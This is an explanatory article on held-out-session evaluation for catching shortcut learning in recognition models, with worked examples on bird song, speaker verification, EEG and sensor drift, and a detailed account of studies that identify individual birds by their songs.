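# Held-Out-Session Evaluation for Detecting Shortcuts in Recognition Models

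## How can a recording session give away the right answer?

Held-out-session evaluation tests recognition models, which identify a person, animal, object or illness from a recording. The evaluator trains the model on some recording sessions and tests it on others. Evaluators more commonly shuffle all the recordings before dividing them into training and test sets, and a model can then score highly by recognising the microphone or the room.

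Suppose an ornithologist wants a program that tells two male birds apart by their song. She records one on Monday beside a river and the other on Thursday in a dry wood. She cuts each recording into 200 clips, trains the program on 160 clips of each bird and tests it on the remaining 80. All the first bird's clips contain the sound of running water, and none of the second bird's do. A program that detected the water and ignored the song would get all 80 right, but would misidentify the first bird if it sang in the wood. Real studies have used similar designs. Stowell, Petrusková and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic acoustic identification of individual animals*, noted that earlier work on identifying birds by sound had relied on a single recording session per individual.

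### The terms

A session is a stretch of recording during which place, device, set-up and surroundings stay nearly constant. An hour of recording beside a river is one session, and a second visit the next morning would begin another. A session artefact is a trace that these conditions leave in the data, such as the sound of the water or the hiss of the recorder. Every recording has artefacts, and they are mostly harmless. But when an artefact correlates with the label, which is the answer the model should give, it becomes a shortcut feature. A shortcut feature predicts the label in the data at hand but stops doing so when conditions change.

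The term "shortcut learning" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2020). Geirhos and colleagues list some earlier names for the phenomenon, including dataset bias, learning under covariate shift, and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. As a toy example, they trained a small neural network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the shapes moved, because it had learned their positions. Shape, position, and the number of white pixels can each be used to solve the original task, so testing on pictures with the same layout can't reveal which of the three a network uses.

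A random split has this weakness because it assigns single clips, images or trials to the training and test sets without regard to session. A held-out-session split puts all items from a session in the same set, so no test session appears in training. The ornithologist cannot use this kind of split with her current data, because holding out the river session would leave the program with no examples of the first bird to learn from.

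Her task is closed-set identification, which means deciding which known individual on a fixed list produced a sample. Verification means deciding whether two samples come from the same individual, who need not be on any list. Some collections serve either task. *KING Speaker Verification* (Higgins and Vermilyea, 1995) describes one such corpus, of 51 male speakers, which the company ITT developed in 1987 for identification or verification over telephone lines.

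Chance level is the score a program would get by guessing without using the recording. It is 50% for two birds with equal numbers of clips, and about 2% for 51 equally frequent speakers. It is also 50% for verification with equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs. Chance level is higher when the classes are unequal. For example, if 90% of the clips belong to one bird, a program that always names that bird is right 90% of the time.

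### How session artefacts get into the data

The KING corpus, for example, contains an artefact from the transmission channel. ITT recorded each speaker in ten sessions, capturing every utterance simultaneously through a high-quality microphone mounted on the telephone handset and through the handset and a long-distance line. According to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *Brief Description of the KING Speech Data Base*, the balance of low and high frequencies in the San Diego telephone recordings shifted between sessions five and six. The description calls this break "The Great Divide" and adds that speaker identification algorithms generally perform poorly across it. The Linguistic Data Consortium puts the first five sessions about a week apart and the next five about a month apart, so the break coincides with a change in schedule. Ageing voices are still an unlikely cause, because the description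 places the change in the telephone channel. A random split over all ten sessions would hide the problem, since every speaker would have training clips from both sides of the divide.

Sensor placement also changes the recording. A microphone a little further from the mouth gives a quieter recording with more echo from the room, and a motion sensor rotated slightly on the wrist records part of the movement in one direction as movement in another. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) found that loudness features drove the predictions of a classifier for dysarthria, a speech disorder caused by poor muscle control. They suggest microphone placement, distance and recording gain as plausible reasons. After they equalised the loudness, the classifier relied on other acoustic features instead, and its F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, with a maximum of 1)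 was 0.83, about the same as before. However, dysarthria itself makes people speak too loudly or too softly, so loudness features may reflect the symptom as well as the recording set-up.

Background is easier to isolate, because researchers can remove everything else. Jouaiti and Ma kept only the stretches without speech in recordings of 128 people who stutter, some recorded in a clinic and others at University College London. A classifier identified the recording site from these silent stretches with an F1 of 0.89, compared with 0.85 from the full audio. Noise-suppression software lowered the F1 for the silent stretches to 0.66 but left the F1 for the full audio at 0.85. One explanation is that the room's echo also changes the speech itself, and noise suppression does not remove that echo. Another is that the two sites recorded different sorts of speakers.

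Their results for diagnosis are more mixed than the paper's abstract suggests. With the same set of features, silence gave a higher score than full audio for dysarthria (0.90 against 0.87), the same score for depression (0.74), and lower scores in both collections of Parkinson's speech (0.46 against 0.74, and 0.65 against 0.75). The tie for depression is less striking than it looks, because 209 of the 275 participants were not depressed, and a program that always answered "not depressed" would score roughly 0.66.

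The Pitt corpus, a standard collection of interviews for detecting Alzheimer's disease from speech, provides a stronger case. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) describes a model trained only on the voices of the people being examined. When given the interviewer's voice instead, it still diagnosed the interviewee correctly in 83.1% of cases, compared with 64.1% in a comparison set. The paper attributes this to environmental factors such as background noise, which interviewer and interviewee share. Interviewers may also talk differently to someone who is confused, which could explain part of the 83.1%. But that could hardly explain why accuracy came close to 100% on the silent stretches, as Jouaiti and Ma report.

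In photographs, the background is scenery or equipment. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach. They also describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The detector had learned to identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token that appears on the scan, and based its predictions partly on the share of pneumonia cases at each hospital. Lighting is harder to remove than background because a lamp or a cloudy sky shifts the brightness and tint of every pixel, including those of the subject, so cropping the picture does not get rid of it.

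Some artefacts build up slowly. Electrodes for brain recordings drift, and so do metal-oxide gas sensors, whose response changes as their surface ages and residues settle on it. Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues (2021), in *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations*, re-examined 18,000 measurements from 72 such sensors, which another group exposed to ten gases in a wind tunnel over 16 months. The recording times in the file names showed that the gases had been tested in batches, often weeks apart. Dennler and colleagues then trained a simple linear classifier on a random 80% of the trials and tested it on the rest, using only the first tenth of a second of each trial, about 20 seconds before the gas entered the tunnel. The classifier named the right gas 94.3% of the time, against a chance level of 10%.

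The usual remedy for drift is to subtract the starting value from each trial. This necessarily reduced accuracy in the first tenth of a second to chance. Five seconds in, while the tunnel was still free of gas, accuracy was clearly above chance again, because the sensors also drift within a trial and did so differently in different batches. At least 17 publications had used these data as a benchmark for gas classification.

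Neighbouring frames of a video can be practically the same picture, so they share far more than a small trace of the session. In a random split with 80% of frames for training, a test frame has at least one of its two immediate neighbours in the training set with probability 1 − 0.2² = 96%. A model can then answer by recalling the neighbour, whatever the picture shows. Duplicates can cause the same problem in text. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) found that 19.4% of the test documents in a naive random split of a popular fake-news corpus also occurred word for word in the training set. Yet when Verma removed these duplicates along with two other leaks, the F1 score fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. The publishers' styles were distinct enough to keep the score high, so deleting copies does not guarantee that the easy cue has gone.

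### Why ordinary training picks up the artefact

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors on labelled examples. It does not take into account why the examples were collected, so a hum that separates two speakers reduces errors just as well as a voice does. Verma states this formally for the news corpus. If each document is divided into its content and its publisher's signature, minimising error on the corpus does not favour the content over the signature. The real articles in the corpus came from a single newswire and the fake ones from other outlets. A classifier given only the topic field and none of the text reached an F1 of 1.000.

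In *How to Evaluate Your Medical Time Series Classification?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a model's score can come from the source alone, using medical signals from patients who each had one fixed diagnosis. They shuffled the diagnoses at random among the patients, which broke any link between signal and disease, then trained and tested a model under a random split. On brain recordings from 88 people, the F1 score barely changed, from 97.56% with the true diagnoses to 97.12% with the shuffled ones. With the true diagnoses and a split that kept each patient's samples entirely in either the training or the test set, it was 50.65%. On heart recordings from 17,596 people, shuffling lowered the score more, from 88.02% to 71.15%, but that was still well above the 59.97% the model reached with true diagnoses on patients it had not seen in training.

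The model in these experiments may have recognised the patient's physiology as much as the session, and the design does not separate the two. The distinction hardly matters here, because either way a model can pass a random split by recognising where a sample came from.

Artefacts also tend to be quick to learn. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) derived this for linear networks, the simplest kind, in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*. In such a network, the error along a direction in the data shrinks with training time t as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and λ, the eigenvalue, grows with the spread of the data along that direction. By the time a direction with λ = 4 has 1% of its initial error left, one with λ = 1 still has 32%. Features shared by most training examples have large eigenvalues. They also keep a larger weight in the trained model because of the scatter within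 each group of examples.

The authors also tested how far this holds in less simple networks. One of their data sets shows water birds and land birds, with 95% of each kind in front of the matching scenery. In a small convolutional network, the features with the largest eigenvalues were located in the scenery. In the ornithologist's recordings the corresponding share is 100%, so training has no exceptions that could correct the mistake. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that, in a set of coloured digits where colour agreed with the label nine times in ten, colour alone accounted for 25.43% of the total spread (variance) in the raw images.

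A network can even rely more on the less accurate of two cues. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). In its artificial data, one cue gave the right label 90% of the time, and the other was no more reliable but had a stronger signal. When that signal was amplified enough, nonlinear networks relied mainly on the stronger, less reliable cue, and deeper networks did so more. Linear models showed little of this bias. In a version with pictures, the image network ResNet-18 relied on the larger of two coloured shapes even when the smaller one predicted the label better. A session's background often fills most of the frame or lasts the whole clip, which makes it highly available.

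These were small networks, but in Verma's comparison the more capable model lost more performance when the topics changed. DistilBERT, a compact pretrained language model, beat the linear classifier on familiar topics, but its average precision (a measure of how well a model ranks the fake articles above the real ones) fell by 12.9 points on new topics, against 5.2 for the linear model. DistilBERT is old and small by current standards, so this is weak evidence about today's largest models.

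### A worked example with two cues

The arithmetic of a shortcut is simple enough to do by hand. The set-up below resembles that of Hermann and colleagues, except that here the artefact is the more predictive cue.

Suppose two individuals, A and B, have the same number of clips, and each clip has a measured voice cue, such as the pitch of a call, and a measured level of room hum. Both measurements are scaled so that the random variation among each individual's clips has a standard deviation of 1, and this variation is normally distributed and independent between the two measurements. A's clips average −0.5 on voice and −2 on hum, while B's average +0.5 and +2, so the two individuals differ by 1 standard deviation in voice and 4 in hum.

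With equal and independent scatter, the best linear classifier weights each cue in proportion to the difference between the two averages, here 1 to 4. It computes

S = 1 × voice + 4 × hum

and answers B if S is above zero and A if it is below. For a clip of B, S averages 1 × 0.5 + 4 × 2 = 8.5. The scatter of S has a standard deviation of √(1² + 4²) = √17 ≈ 4.12. The average clip of B therefore lies 8.5 / 4.12 ≈ 2.06 standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and a normal distribution has 98.0% of its mass above that threshold. By symmetry the figure for A is the same. Under a random split the averages in the test set equal those in the training set, and the score is 98.0%.

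Almost all of this accuracy comes from the hum. A classifier that used only the hum would score 97.7%, because each class mean would lie 2 standard deviations from the threshold. Adding the voice raises the score by 0.3 points. A classifier that used only the voice would score 69.1%, because each class mean would lie half a standard deviation from the threshold.

The same classifier can now be tested on new recordings of both individuals. If both are recorded in a third room whose hum is midway between the old levels, the hum averages zero for each. S then averages 0.5 for B, which is 0.5 / 4.12 ≈ 0.12 standard deviations above the threshold, and the score is 54.8%. If the two have swapped rooms, S averages 0.5 − 8 = −7.5 for B, which is 1.82 standard deviations below the threshold, and the score is 3.4%, far below the chance level of 50%. If each individual has kept its hum, as a bird that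 never leaves its stretch of river might, the score is again 98.0%. It is also common in practice for both to move into B's old room. The classifier then labels nearly every clip as B, and is right for 98.0% of B's clips and 3.4% of A's, an average of 50.7%.

| Hum in the test recordings | Both cues, weighted 1 to 4 | Hum only | Voice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sessions as in training (random split) | 98.0% | 97.7% | 69.1% |
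| New sessions, each individual keeps its hum | 98.0% | 97.7% | 69.1% |
| New sessions, hum midway for both | 54.8% | 50.0% | 69.1% |
| New sessions, both in B's old room | 50.7% | 50.0% | 69.1% |
| New sessions, hums swapped | 3.4% | 2.3% | 69.1% |

The session gap is the random-split score minus the held-out-session score, for the same model and the same amount of training data. For the two-cue classifier, the gap is 43.2 points when the hum is midway, 94.6 when the hums are swapped, and zero when each individual keeps its hum. The classifier and its reliance on the hum are the same in all three cases, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the hum in the new sessions.

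A shortcut that only partly survives can still improve accuracy. If the difference in hum shrinks but keeps its direction, the two-cue classifier beats the voice-only one as long as more than about a fifth of the old difference remains. To do so, S must average more than 0.5 × 4.12 ≈ 2.06 for B, which requires an average hum above 0.39, compared with 2 before. If the difference reverses and exceeds a sixteenth of its old size, the two-cue classifier does worse than chance.

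The 54.8% understates how much the recordings reveal about identity. The voices differ as much in the new sessions as they did before, and a voice-only classifier gets 69.1% on the same clips. The other classifier scores more than 14 points lower because it still multiplies the hum by four. The hum no longer separates A from B, but it still varies at random from clip to clip and contributes 16/17 of the variance of S, while the voice contributes only 1/17.

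## How is a held-out-session evaluation carried out?

Suppose the ornithologist goes back and records each bird in six sessions, on different days and, as far as possible, in different places, so that she can hold some sessions out. She cuts 100 clips from each of the 12 sessions, for a total of 1,200 clips. The evaluation then runs as follows.

1. Decide what counts as a session. For her, a new one begins whenever the day or the place changes or she moves the recorder.
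2. Label every clip with its session. If she makes extra training clips by adding noise to existing ones, each copy keeps the label of its original. If nobody noted the sessions, she has to reconstruct them, for instance from timestamps.
3. Hold out whole sessions. She trains on five sessions of each bird (1,000 clips) and tests on the remaining one of each (200 clips). She can do this once, or in rotation until every session has served as a test session.
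4. Fit everything on the training sessions only. This covers normalisation (putting the measurements on a common scale), feature selection and the tuning of settings. To choose between models, she sets aside a further session of each bird, so closed-set identification with model selection needs at least three sessions per individual.
5. Score every test session separately before averaging.
6. Repeat the evaluation with a random split that has the same number of training clips for each bird, to obtain the session gap.

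### What counts as one session

Step 1 takes the most judgement. Recordings made minutes apart can share nearly all their artefacts, in which case training on one and testing on the other barely tests the model under new conditions.

Schroeder, Fairclough and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics*, found this problem in electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. They trained classifiers to distinguish easier from harder memory tasks. In one of their data sets, volunteers came on three days and did all three runs of a task back to back each day. Holding out single runs from the first day gave accuracies 10.1% higher on average than holding out whole days, although the single-day classifiers had only a third as much training data. Back-to-back runs share electrode positions and the volunteer's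 tiredness, so a held-out run was similar to runs in the training set.

The opposite mistake is to define a session too widely, which leaves too few sessions. If the ornithologist counted each spring as one session, her test would be demanding, but she would need years to collect six sessions. When recordings are plentiful, the wider definition is safer.

### Keeping the test sessions out of every choice

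*Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), a tutorial aimed mainly at biomedical researchers, lists the operations that should use only the training data. Besides those in step 4, the list includes filling in missing values and setting the decision threshold.

Normalisation can leak information from the test sessions into training, even though it doesn't use the labels. If the ornithologist subtracts the average of all 1,200 clips, the test sessions affect the values the program learns from. Baygin and colleagues constructed an example with four batches of signals that differed in their averages and class proportions. Normalising over all the data gave 88.3% accuracy, and normalising over the training data gave 82.5%. They chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so the 5.8-point difference doesn't indicate how large the effect is in real studies.

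Feature selection on all the data can do more damage. With 60 randomly labelled recordings and 10,000 meaningless measurements of each, the best measurements will correlate with the labels at nearly 0.5 by chance alone. A researcher who picks the top few using all 60 labels has already used the labels of the test recordings, and splitting the data afterwards does not undo that.

Choosing between models based on their test-session scores has a similar effect. Suppose 50 models all have a true accuracy of 86%, and a researcher tries each on the same 200 test cases. Baygin and colleagues calculate that the highest score will be 91.2% on average, assuming the 50 scores vary independently. Real models make many of the same mistakes, which shrinks the effect, but correlated test clips enlarge it by making every score noisier.

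The data for model selection should also consist of whole sessions. If the ornithologist shuffled the clips from her training sessions to compare settings, she would pick the settings that make the best use of the hum. The score on new sessions would then be correct, but the program would be badly chosen. With six outer rounds, five inner rounds and 20 candidate settings, a full rotation at both levels requires training 6 × (5 × 20 + 1) = 606 models. This is easy for a linear classifier but infeasible for a large network, for which Baygin and colleagues accept a single division into training, selection and test sets.

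The data used to pretrain a model may already contain the test sessions, and no split can solve this problem. The tutorial recommends documenting the pretraining sources, checking them for overlap where possible, and disclosing what remains unknown.

### Scoring sessions and matching the random split

An average can hide a session in which the model fails. In another constructed example from Baygin and colleagues, a model scores 89%, 80% and 61% at three hospitals it was not trained on, and the pooled figure of 76.7% does not describe its performance at any of them well.

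Each of the ornithologist's sessions contains only one of the two birds, so a program that names the first bird for every clip scores 100% in six sessions and 0% in the other six. She should look at the scores for each bird separately before combining them.

When sessions differ in size, the evaluator also has to choose between averaging over sessions and averaging over clips. If a model gets 90% of clips right in a session of 10 and 80% in a session of 90, its average over sessions is 85%, but its average over clips is 81%. The first estimates performance in a typical session, and the second estimates performance on a typical clip. Either can be the right figure to report, as long as the evaluator says which it is.

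Schroeder and colleagues compared splits that used different amounts of training data. The random split used 90% of the data for training, while the split that held out whole blocks of recording used 67%. One classifier, which learned its own combinations of electrodes, averaged 85.2% under the random split and 69.8% under the block split. The extra training data may account for some of that 15.4-point gap. A classifier with fewer parameters, which compared how strongly the electrodes varied together, averaged 74.6% under the random split and 67.4% under the block split. The difference between the classifiers suggests that the amount of data was not the only cause of the gap, though the first classifier may simply have needed more data.

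The choice of split changed which classifier looked better. For the harder pairs of tasks, the second classifier did significantly better than all the others when trained on the first block alone. The first classifier beat it under the random split.

The ornithologist can also compare two models on the same test clips, so that a gap between their scores can't be due to the held-out sessions being more difficult. She sets aside half of the clips from the two held-out sessions, 100 clips, for testing. She trains the first model on 1,000 clips from the other sessions, and the second on the same set with 100 clips replaced by the other half of the held-out clips. Any difference in score comes from the replacement, but it can have causes other than a shortcut.

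### Building pairs for verification

In closed-set identification, every individual must appear in both the training and the test sessions. In verification, which compares pairs of samples, the evaluator must also control whether the two samples in a pair come from the same session.

Imagine 20 people who all attend the same four sessions and give five voice clips in each. The 400 clips form 79,800 pairs:

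| | Same session | Different sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Same person | 800 | 3,000 |
| Different persons | 19,000 | 57,000 |

A program could ignore the voices and answer "same person" whenever the backgrounds match. If the evaluator takes all same-person pairs from within a session and all different-person pairs from across sessions, the program scores 100%. If every pair comes from two different sessions, and half the pairs are same-person, the program always answers "different" and scores 50%.

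The evaluator can make the test harder for a program that relies only on the background by taking same-person pairs from different sessions and half of the different-person pairs from the same session. The program then gets all the same-person pairs and half of the different-person pairs wrong, so it scores 25%. This design is better because a program that relies partly on the background will accept too many of the same-session pairs, which the evaluator can show by reporting the error rate for each kind of pair.

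Same-person pairs from different sessions also reflect real use, in which a verification system compares a new sample with one the person gave at enrolment, usually days or months earlier.

Sometimes different people never share a session, for example when they phone in one at a time. Randomly drawn pairs then favour a program that compares only backgrounds. With four sessions per person and five clips per session, 800 of the 3,800 same-person pairs match two clips from the same session, and none of the different-person pairs do. The program gets 21% of the same-person pairs and 100% of the different-person pairs right, or 60.5% on a balanced set. The evaluator can leave out the same-session pairs and look for the nearest substitute for different people sharing a session, such as two people who used the same telephone on the same day.

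The training pairs need the same treatment, and no session should supply both training and test pairs. If the system has to verify people who were not in its training data, the test pairs should also come from such people.

### Sessions, later dates, persons or sites

An evaluator can also hold out units other than sessions. Baygin and colleagues stress that each of these designs estimates performance under different conditions of use, so they are not weaker and stronger versions of one test.

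| Held out | Deployment question | What training and test data may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | Does the model work on another occasion? | Persons, sites, devices |
| Later dates | Will a model trained on past recordings keep working? | Persons, sites, devices |
| Persons | Does the model work for someone new? | Sites, devices, sometimes sessions |
| Sites | Does the model work in a new place? | Types of device, ways of collecting data |

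What to hold out depends on the task. Evaluators cannot hold out persons in closed-set identification, because the persons are the labels. In diagnosis, holding out sessions is not enough to support a claim about new patients, because the model may recognise a patient from a training session.

Holding out each session in turn lets a model train on recordings made after the test session, which testing only on later dates prevents. If the sensor drifts, the training set can then include recordings from both before and after the test session. The KING corpus, for example, has a break after session five. Leaving out one session at a time keeps at least four sessions from the same side of the break as the test session in the training set. Training on the first five sessions and testing on the last five leaves none from that side.

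*Take it Personally* (Kunc, Kazienko and Saganowski, 2026) compared holding out people with holding out later dates. The task was to detect moments of intense emotion from a smartwatch's pulse signal, using 3,066 self-reports that 24 people gave in daily life. When one person at a time was held out, a model pretrained on other people's signals did not beat naive baselines. The same pretrained model recognised physical activity well in people outside its training data, so the signal was usable.

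They then divided each person's days in order, using the first 30% for training, the next 20% for model selection and the last 50% for testing. The test portion was unusually large because participants tend to send fewer self-reports as a study goes on. They trained one version of the model on other people only, another on other people plus the person's own early days, and a third on those early days alone. They tested all three on the same days, and the person's own data mattered more than the pretraining. A good score on later days is therefore weak evidence of how well such a watch would work for a new owner on the first day.

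Evaluations usually include few sites. Baygin and colleagues point out that 10,000 images from three hospitals provide only three tests of how a model performs at a new hospital, and they advise showing the result for each hospital. In *Beyond the Fold*, Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues (2026) propose a related design for detecting facial movements, in which a model is trained on several data sets and tested on an unseen one. A new data set usually has different cameras, participants and annotators, so a drop in score cannot be attributed to the recording conditions alone.

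### How uncertain is the score?

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on five held-out sessions of 200 clips each, and it gets 80% of the 1,000 clips right. If the clips were independent, the standard error (the typical distance between such a score and the true accuracy) would be √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.3 points. But clips from one session tend to be easy or difficult together. The effective sample size corrects for this:

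effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of clips and m is the number per session. The correlation ρ measures how strongly the model's answers on two clips from the same session tend to be right or wrong together. With ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the 1,000 clips are equivalent to about 48 independent clips. The standard error becomes √(0.8 × 0.2 / 48), or 5.8 percentage points.

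A correlation of 0.1 sounds negligible. At 80% accuracy, though, it means that the accuracies of individual sessions scatter around 80% with a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2), or 12.6 points. Five sessions are not many for averaging out differences of that size, and cutting more clips from them hardly helps:

| Test sessions | Clips per session | All clips | Effective sample (ρ = 0.1) | Standard error at 80% |
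|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 34 | 6.8 points |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 48 | 5.8 points |
| 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 5.7 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 92 | 4.2 points |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 345 | 2.2 points |

With five sessions, the effective sample size cannot exceed 5 / 0.1 = 50, no matter how many clips are labeled. An evaluator with limited time should therefore record more sessions and label fewer clips from each.

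Baygin and colleagues work through a case with stronger correlation (ρ = 0.6), in which 600 EEG segments from 30 people also count as about 48 independent segments. Since ρ is rarely known precisely, they recommend treating the number of independent units as the main measure of sample size.

Resampling by session avoids the need to estimate ρ. Suppose the five sessions score 92%, 88%, 84%, 76% and 60%, an average of 80%. The evaluator draws five sessions at random with replacement, so some may come up more than once and others not at all. She records their average score, repeats this several thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. The standard deviation of the averages is about 5.1 points. Resampling single clips instead would give 1.3 points, because it treats all the clips as independent.

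Even 5.1 is slightly too low, because with k sessions the method understates the standard error by a factor of √((k − 1)/k). The usual formula, which divides the sample standard deviation by √k, gives 5.7. With only five sessions, the 95% interval should also extend 2.78 standard errors each way instead of 1.96, so it runs from about 64% to 96%.

Resampling has another weakness when the sessions take turns as test data, because the models in different rounds share most of their training data. Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, measured the consequences in simulations. Between 20 and 80 simulated participants each contributed 8 to 30 stretches of sensor data, with labels that were unrelated to the signals. No participant's data appeared in both the training and test sets. A sound test at the 5% level should report an effect in about 5% of such runs. Treating the stretches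 as independent produced false findings in 70% to 80% of runs, and adding participants did not lower that rate. Resampling whole participants still produced false findings in 10% to 17%. The scores stayed close to chance on average, so the false findings came from the estimates of uncertainty.

Alve's remedy is a permutation test. The evaluator shuffles the labels among the participants, with all of a participant's data receiving the same new label, and reruns the entire analysis, including the division into folds (the groups that take turns as test data), the tuning and the choice of model. After doing this B times, she computes

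p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

This produced false findings in 2.5% to 10% of the runs. In another simulation with eight candidate models, the false-finding rate was 24% when the labels were shuffled only after the best model was chosen, and 4% when the choice was repeated for each shuffle. Each percentage comes from a few dozen runs, so the ordering of the methods is more reliable than the exact values.

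The same test works with sessions in place of participants if each session has a single label, but it needs enough sessions. With three sessions of each bird, the ornithologist could assign the two names to the sessions in only 20 ways. Swapping the two names gives the same score, so the smallest possible p is 2/20, or 10%, however well the program does. With six sessions of each bird there are 924 ways, and p can fall to 0.2%. She also needs to have recorded both birds under comparable conditions. If she always recorded one of them at dawn, a low p might only mean that the program can tell dawn recordings from others.

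When units are assigned to folds at random, the result also depends on which units end up together. On smartphone data from 38 students, seven of them with signs of depression, Alve repeated the evaluation with six random divisions into folds. The area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, varied from roughly 0.62 to 0.82. Leaving out one session at a time avoids this source of uncertainty because the sessions themselves determine the folds.

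Hinduja and colleagues measured the same effect in a standard facial-movement dataset. Reassigning people to the three folds changed the F1 score by up to ±0.065 (a 95% margin), while the published methods they list differ by only 0.041 from best to worst. They conclude that much of that ranking could be noise. Their comparison somewhat overstates the noise, because the margin is for a single fold and a single facial movement, while published scores average over several of each. Also, when competing models are tested on the same folds, part of the variation from fold assignment affects them all in the same way.

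Comparing models on the same folds still requires a correction for shared training data. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, one model leads another by an average of 2.5 points over 50 splits, and the differences have a standard deviation of 4 points. The naive standard error is 4 × √(1/50) = 0.57 points, which makes the lead look highly significant (p = 0.00006). A standard correction adds the ratio of test to training data, here 1/9, under the square root. This raises the standard error to 4 × √(1/50 + 1/9) = 1.45 points and p to 0.09.

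## What has it shown for animals identified by sound or photograph?

A male songbird usually sings in his own territory, and a recordist cannot make him sing in another male's. Recordings of his song therefore usually include the background sounds of that territory. In *Automatic acoustic identification of individuals in multiple species*, Stowell, Petrusková and colleagues (2019) tried to find out how much a classifier relies on the song and how much on the background.

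The team chose three species with songs of different complexity. The little owl repeats a one-syllable call that seems to change little over the years. A male tree pipit has about 11 kinds of syllable, which he recombines from song to song, but his repertoire stays the same. A male chiffchaff has 9 to 24 kinds and may replace them, and the repertoires of the males in this study differed almost completely between years. All recordings were made with the same model of microphone, so any shortcut available to a classifier would mostly have come from the surroundings.

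### Testing on later days and in later years

The classifier was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs were the average strength of 40 frequency bands in each clip and how much each band varied over time. In some runs, the team replaced the bands with features that an algorithm had learned from the recordings without using the labels.

All test recordings came from different days than the training recordings, either in the same breeding season or in a later year. Stowell and colleagues ran no random split, so their study gives no session gap. It compares test sessions close to the training sessions with test sessions further away. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), given here as a percentage, so guessing yields 50%. The chiffchaffs had three tests:

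| Chiffchaff test | Birds | Training files | Test files | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same season, other days | 13 | 5,107 | 1,131 | above 85% |
| Same, with 15 training files per bird | 13 | 195 | 1,131 | about 70–80% |
| Later year | 10 | 324 | 201 | about 60% |

A shortcut may not account for the whole fall in AUC from 85% to 60%, because the classifier in the last row had only about 32 training files per bird, compared with 393 in the first row. The classifier in the middle row had even fewer files and still reached 70–80%, so a shortage of data does not explain the last 10 to 20 points.

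Their cause is less clear. The background had a year or more to change, and some males may have moved. The songs had changed too, so even a classifier that ignored the background would still have struggled with a repertoire that wasn't in its training data. Real change in the subject complicates any comparison over long intervals, and chiffchaffs are an extreme case.

Tree pipits are a better guide because their repertoires are stable and both tests on them used 409 training files from 10 birds. Stowell and colleagues count the pipits among their successes with the improved classifier and name the chiffchaffs in later years as the one exception.

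Recognition also worked well for the little owls across years, but few of them wore rings, so the researchers inferred each bird's identity from its territory and call pattern. An owl whose call had changed over the winter would probably have been counted as a different owl. This labelling favours birds with stable calls, which are the easiest for a classifier to recognise. The chiffchaff results do not have this problem because those birds wore coloured rings.

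### Removing the song, or swapping its background

Recordists normally throw away the stretches in which the bird is silent. Stowell and colleagues kept them and used them in three ways.

The first was a background-only test. They trained a classifier on song, then checked whether it could still identify the right bird from stretches of the test-day recordings without song. For chiffchaffs, with one day between training and test recordings, the AUC was close to 70%. For tree pipits, with weeks in between, it was at chance. The two species live in different habitats, so the interval may not fully explain the difference. Still, the chiffchaff result suggests that the background changes too little in one day for the next day's recording to count as a new session. The AUC above 85% came from recordings with that same one-day gap.

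A classifier that can identify a bird from the silent stretches of its recordings might still rely on the song when there is one. To test this, the researchers used the silent stretches in a second way, adding background sound from another bird's recordings to every test song. If the classifier relies on song, its answers should barely change, because the result resembles the same bird singing with a little extra noise. If it relies on background, it should name the other bird more often or become less accurate in general.

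The AUC fell sharply in only one case, the chiffchaffs tested within a season with the simple frequency-band features. Stowell and colleagues suspect from this that some earlier bird studies reported scores that were too high. In the tests on later years, adding another background barely changed the AUC, which rose slightly. This is only weak evidence that the classifier ignored the background, because the added background presumably also came from the later year and may no longer have resembled anything in the training recordings. It would then have been unlikely to mislead even a classifier that had learned to rely on background sound.

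The third use was to weaken the shortcut during training. The researchers mixed each song with a background from every other bird, so with 13 chiffchaffs each recording became 13 training clips, the original and 12 mixtures. If each bird has n recordings, bird A's own background is in all 13n of its clips and in n clips from each of the 12 other birds, a further 12n. Before mixing, every clip with that background belonged to A. After mixing, 13/25 of them do, or 52%. If the background carried no information about which bird was singing, the share would be 1/13, or about 8%. Mixing therefore weakens the shortcut considerably but doesn't remove it, because the original background remains in every clip.

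Mixing also makes the training set much larger, which could improve a classifier by itself. To check this, the researchers built a training set of the original size, half original clips and half mixtures. With the learned features, the AUC for chiffchaffs within a season was 92.6%, the same as with the enlarged set. With the simple features it was 89.9%, a little lower than with the enlarged set but better than without mixing. So most of the benefit did not depend on having more clips.

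Across the three species, mixing and learned features together raised the scores on song in most cases and left the scores on background alone about the same. They also made the classifier's outputs 2 to 6 times less sensitive to an added background. This is good evidence that the improvement came from better use of the song. Recognition of the chiffchaffs in later years remained poor, but their songs had changed so much that no treatment of the background could be expected to fix this.

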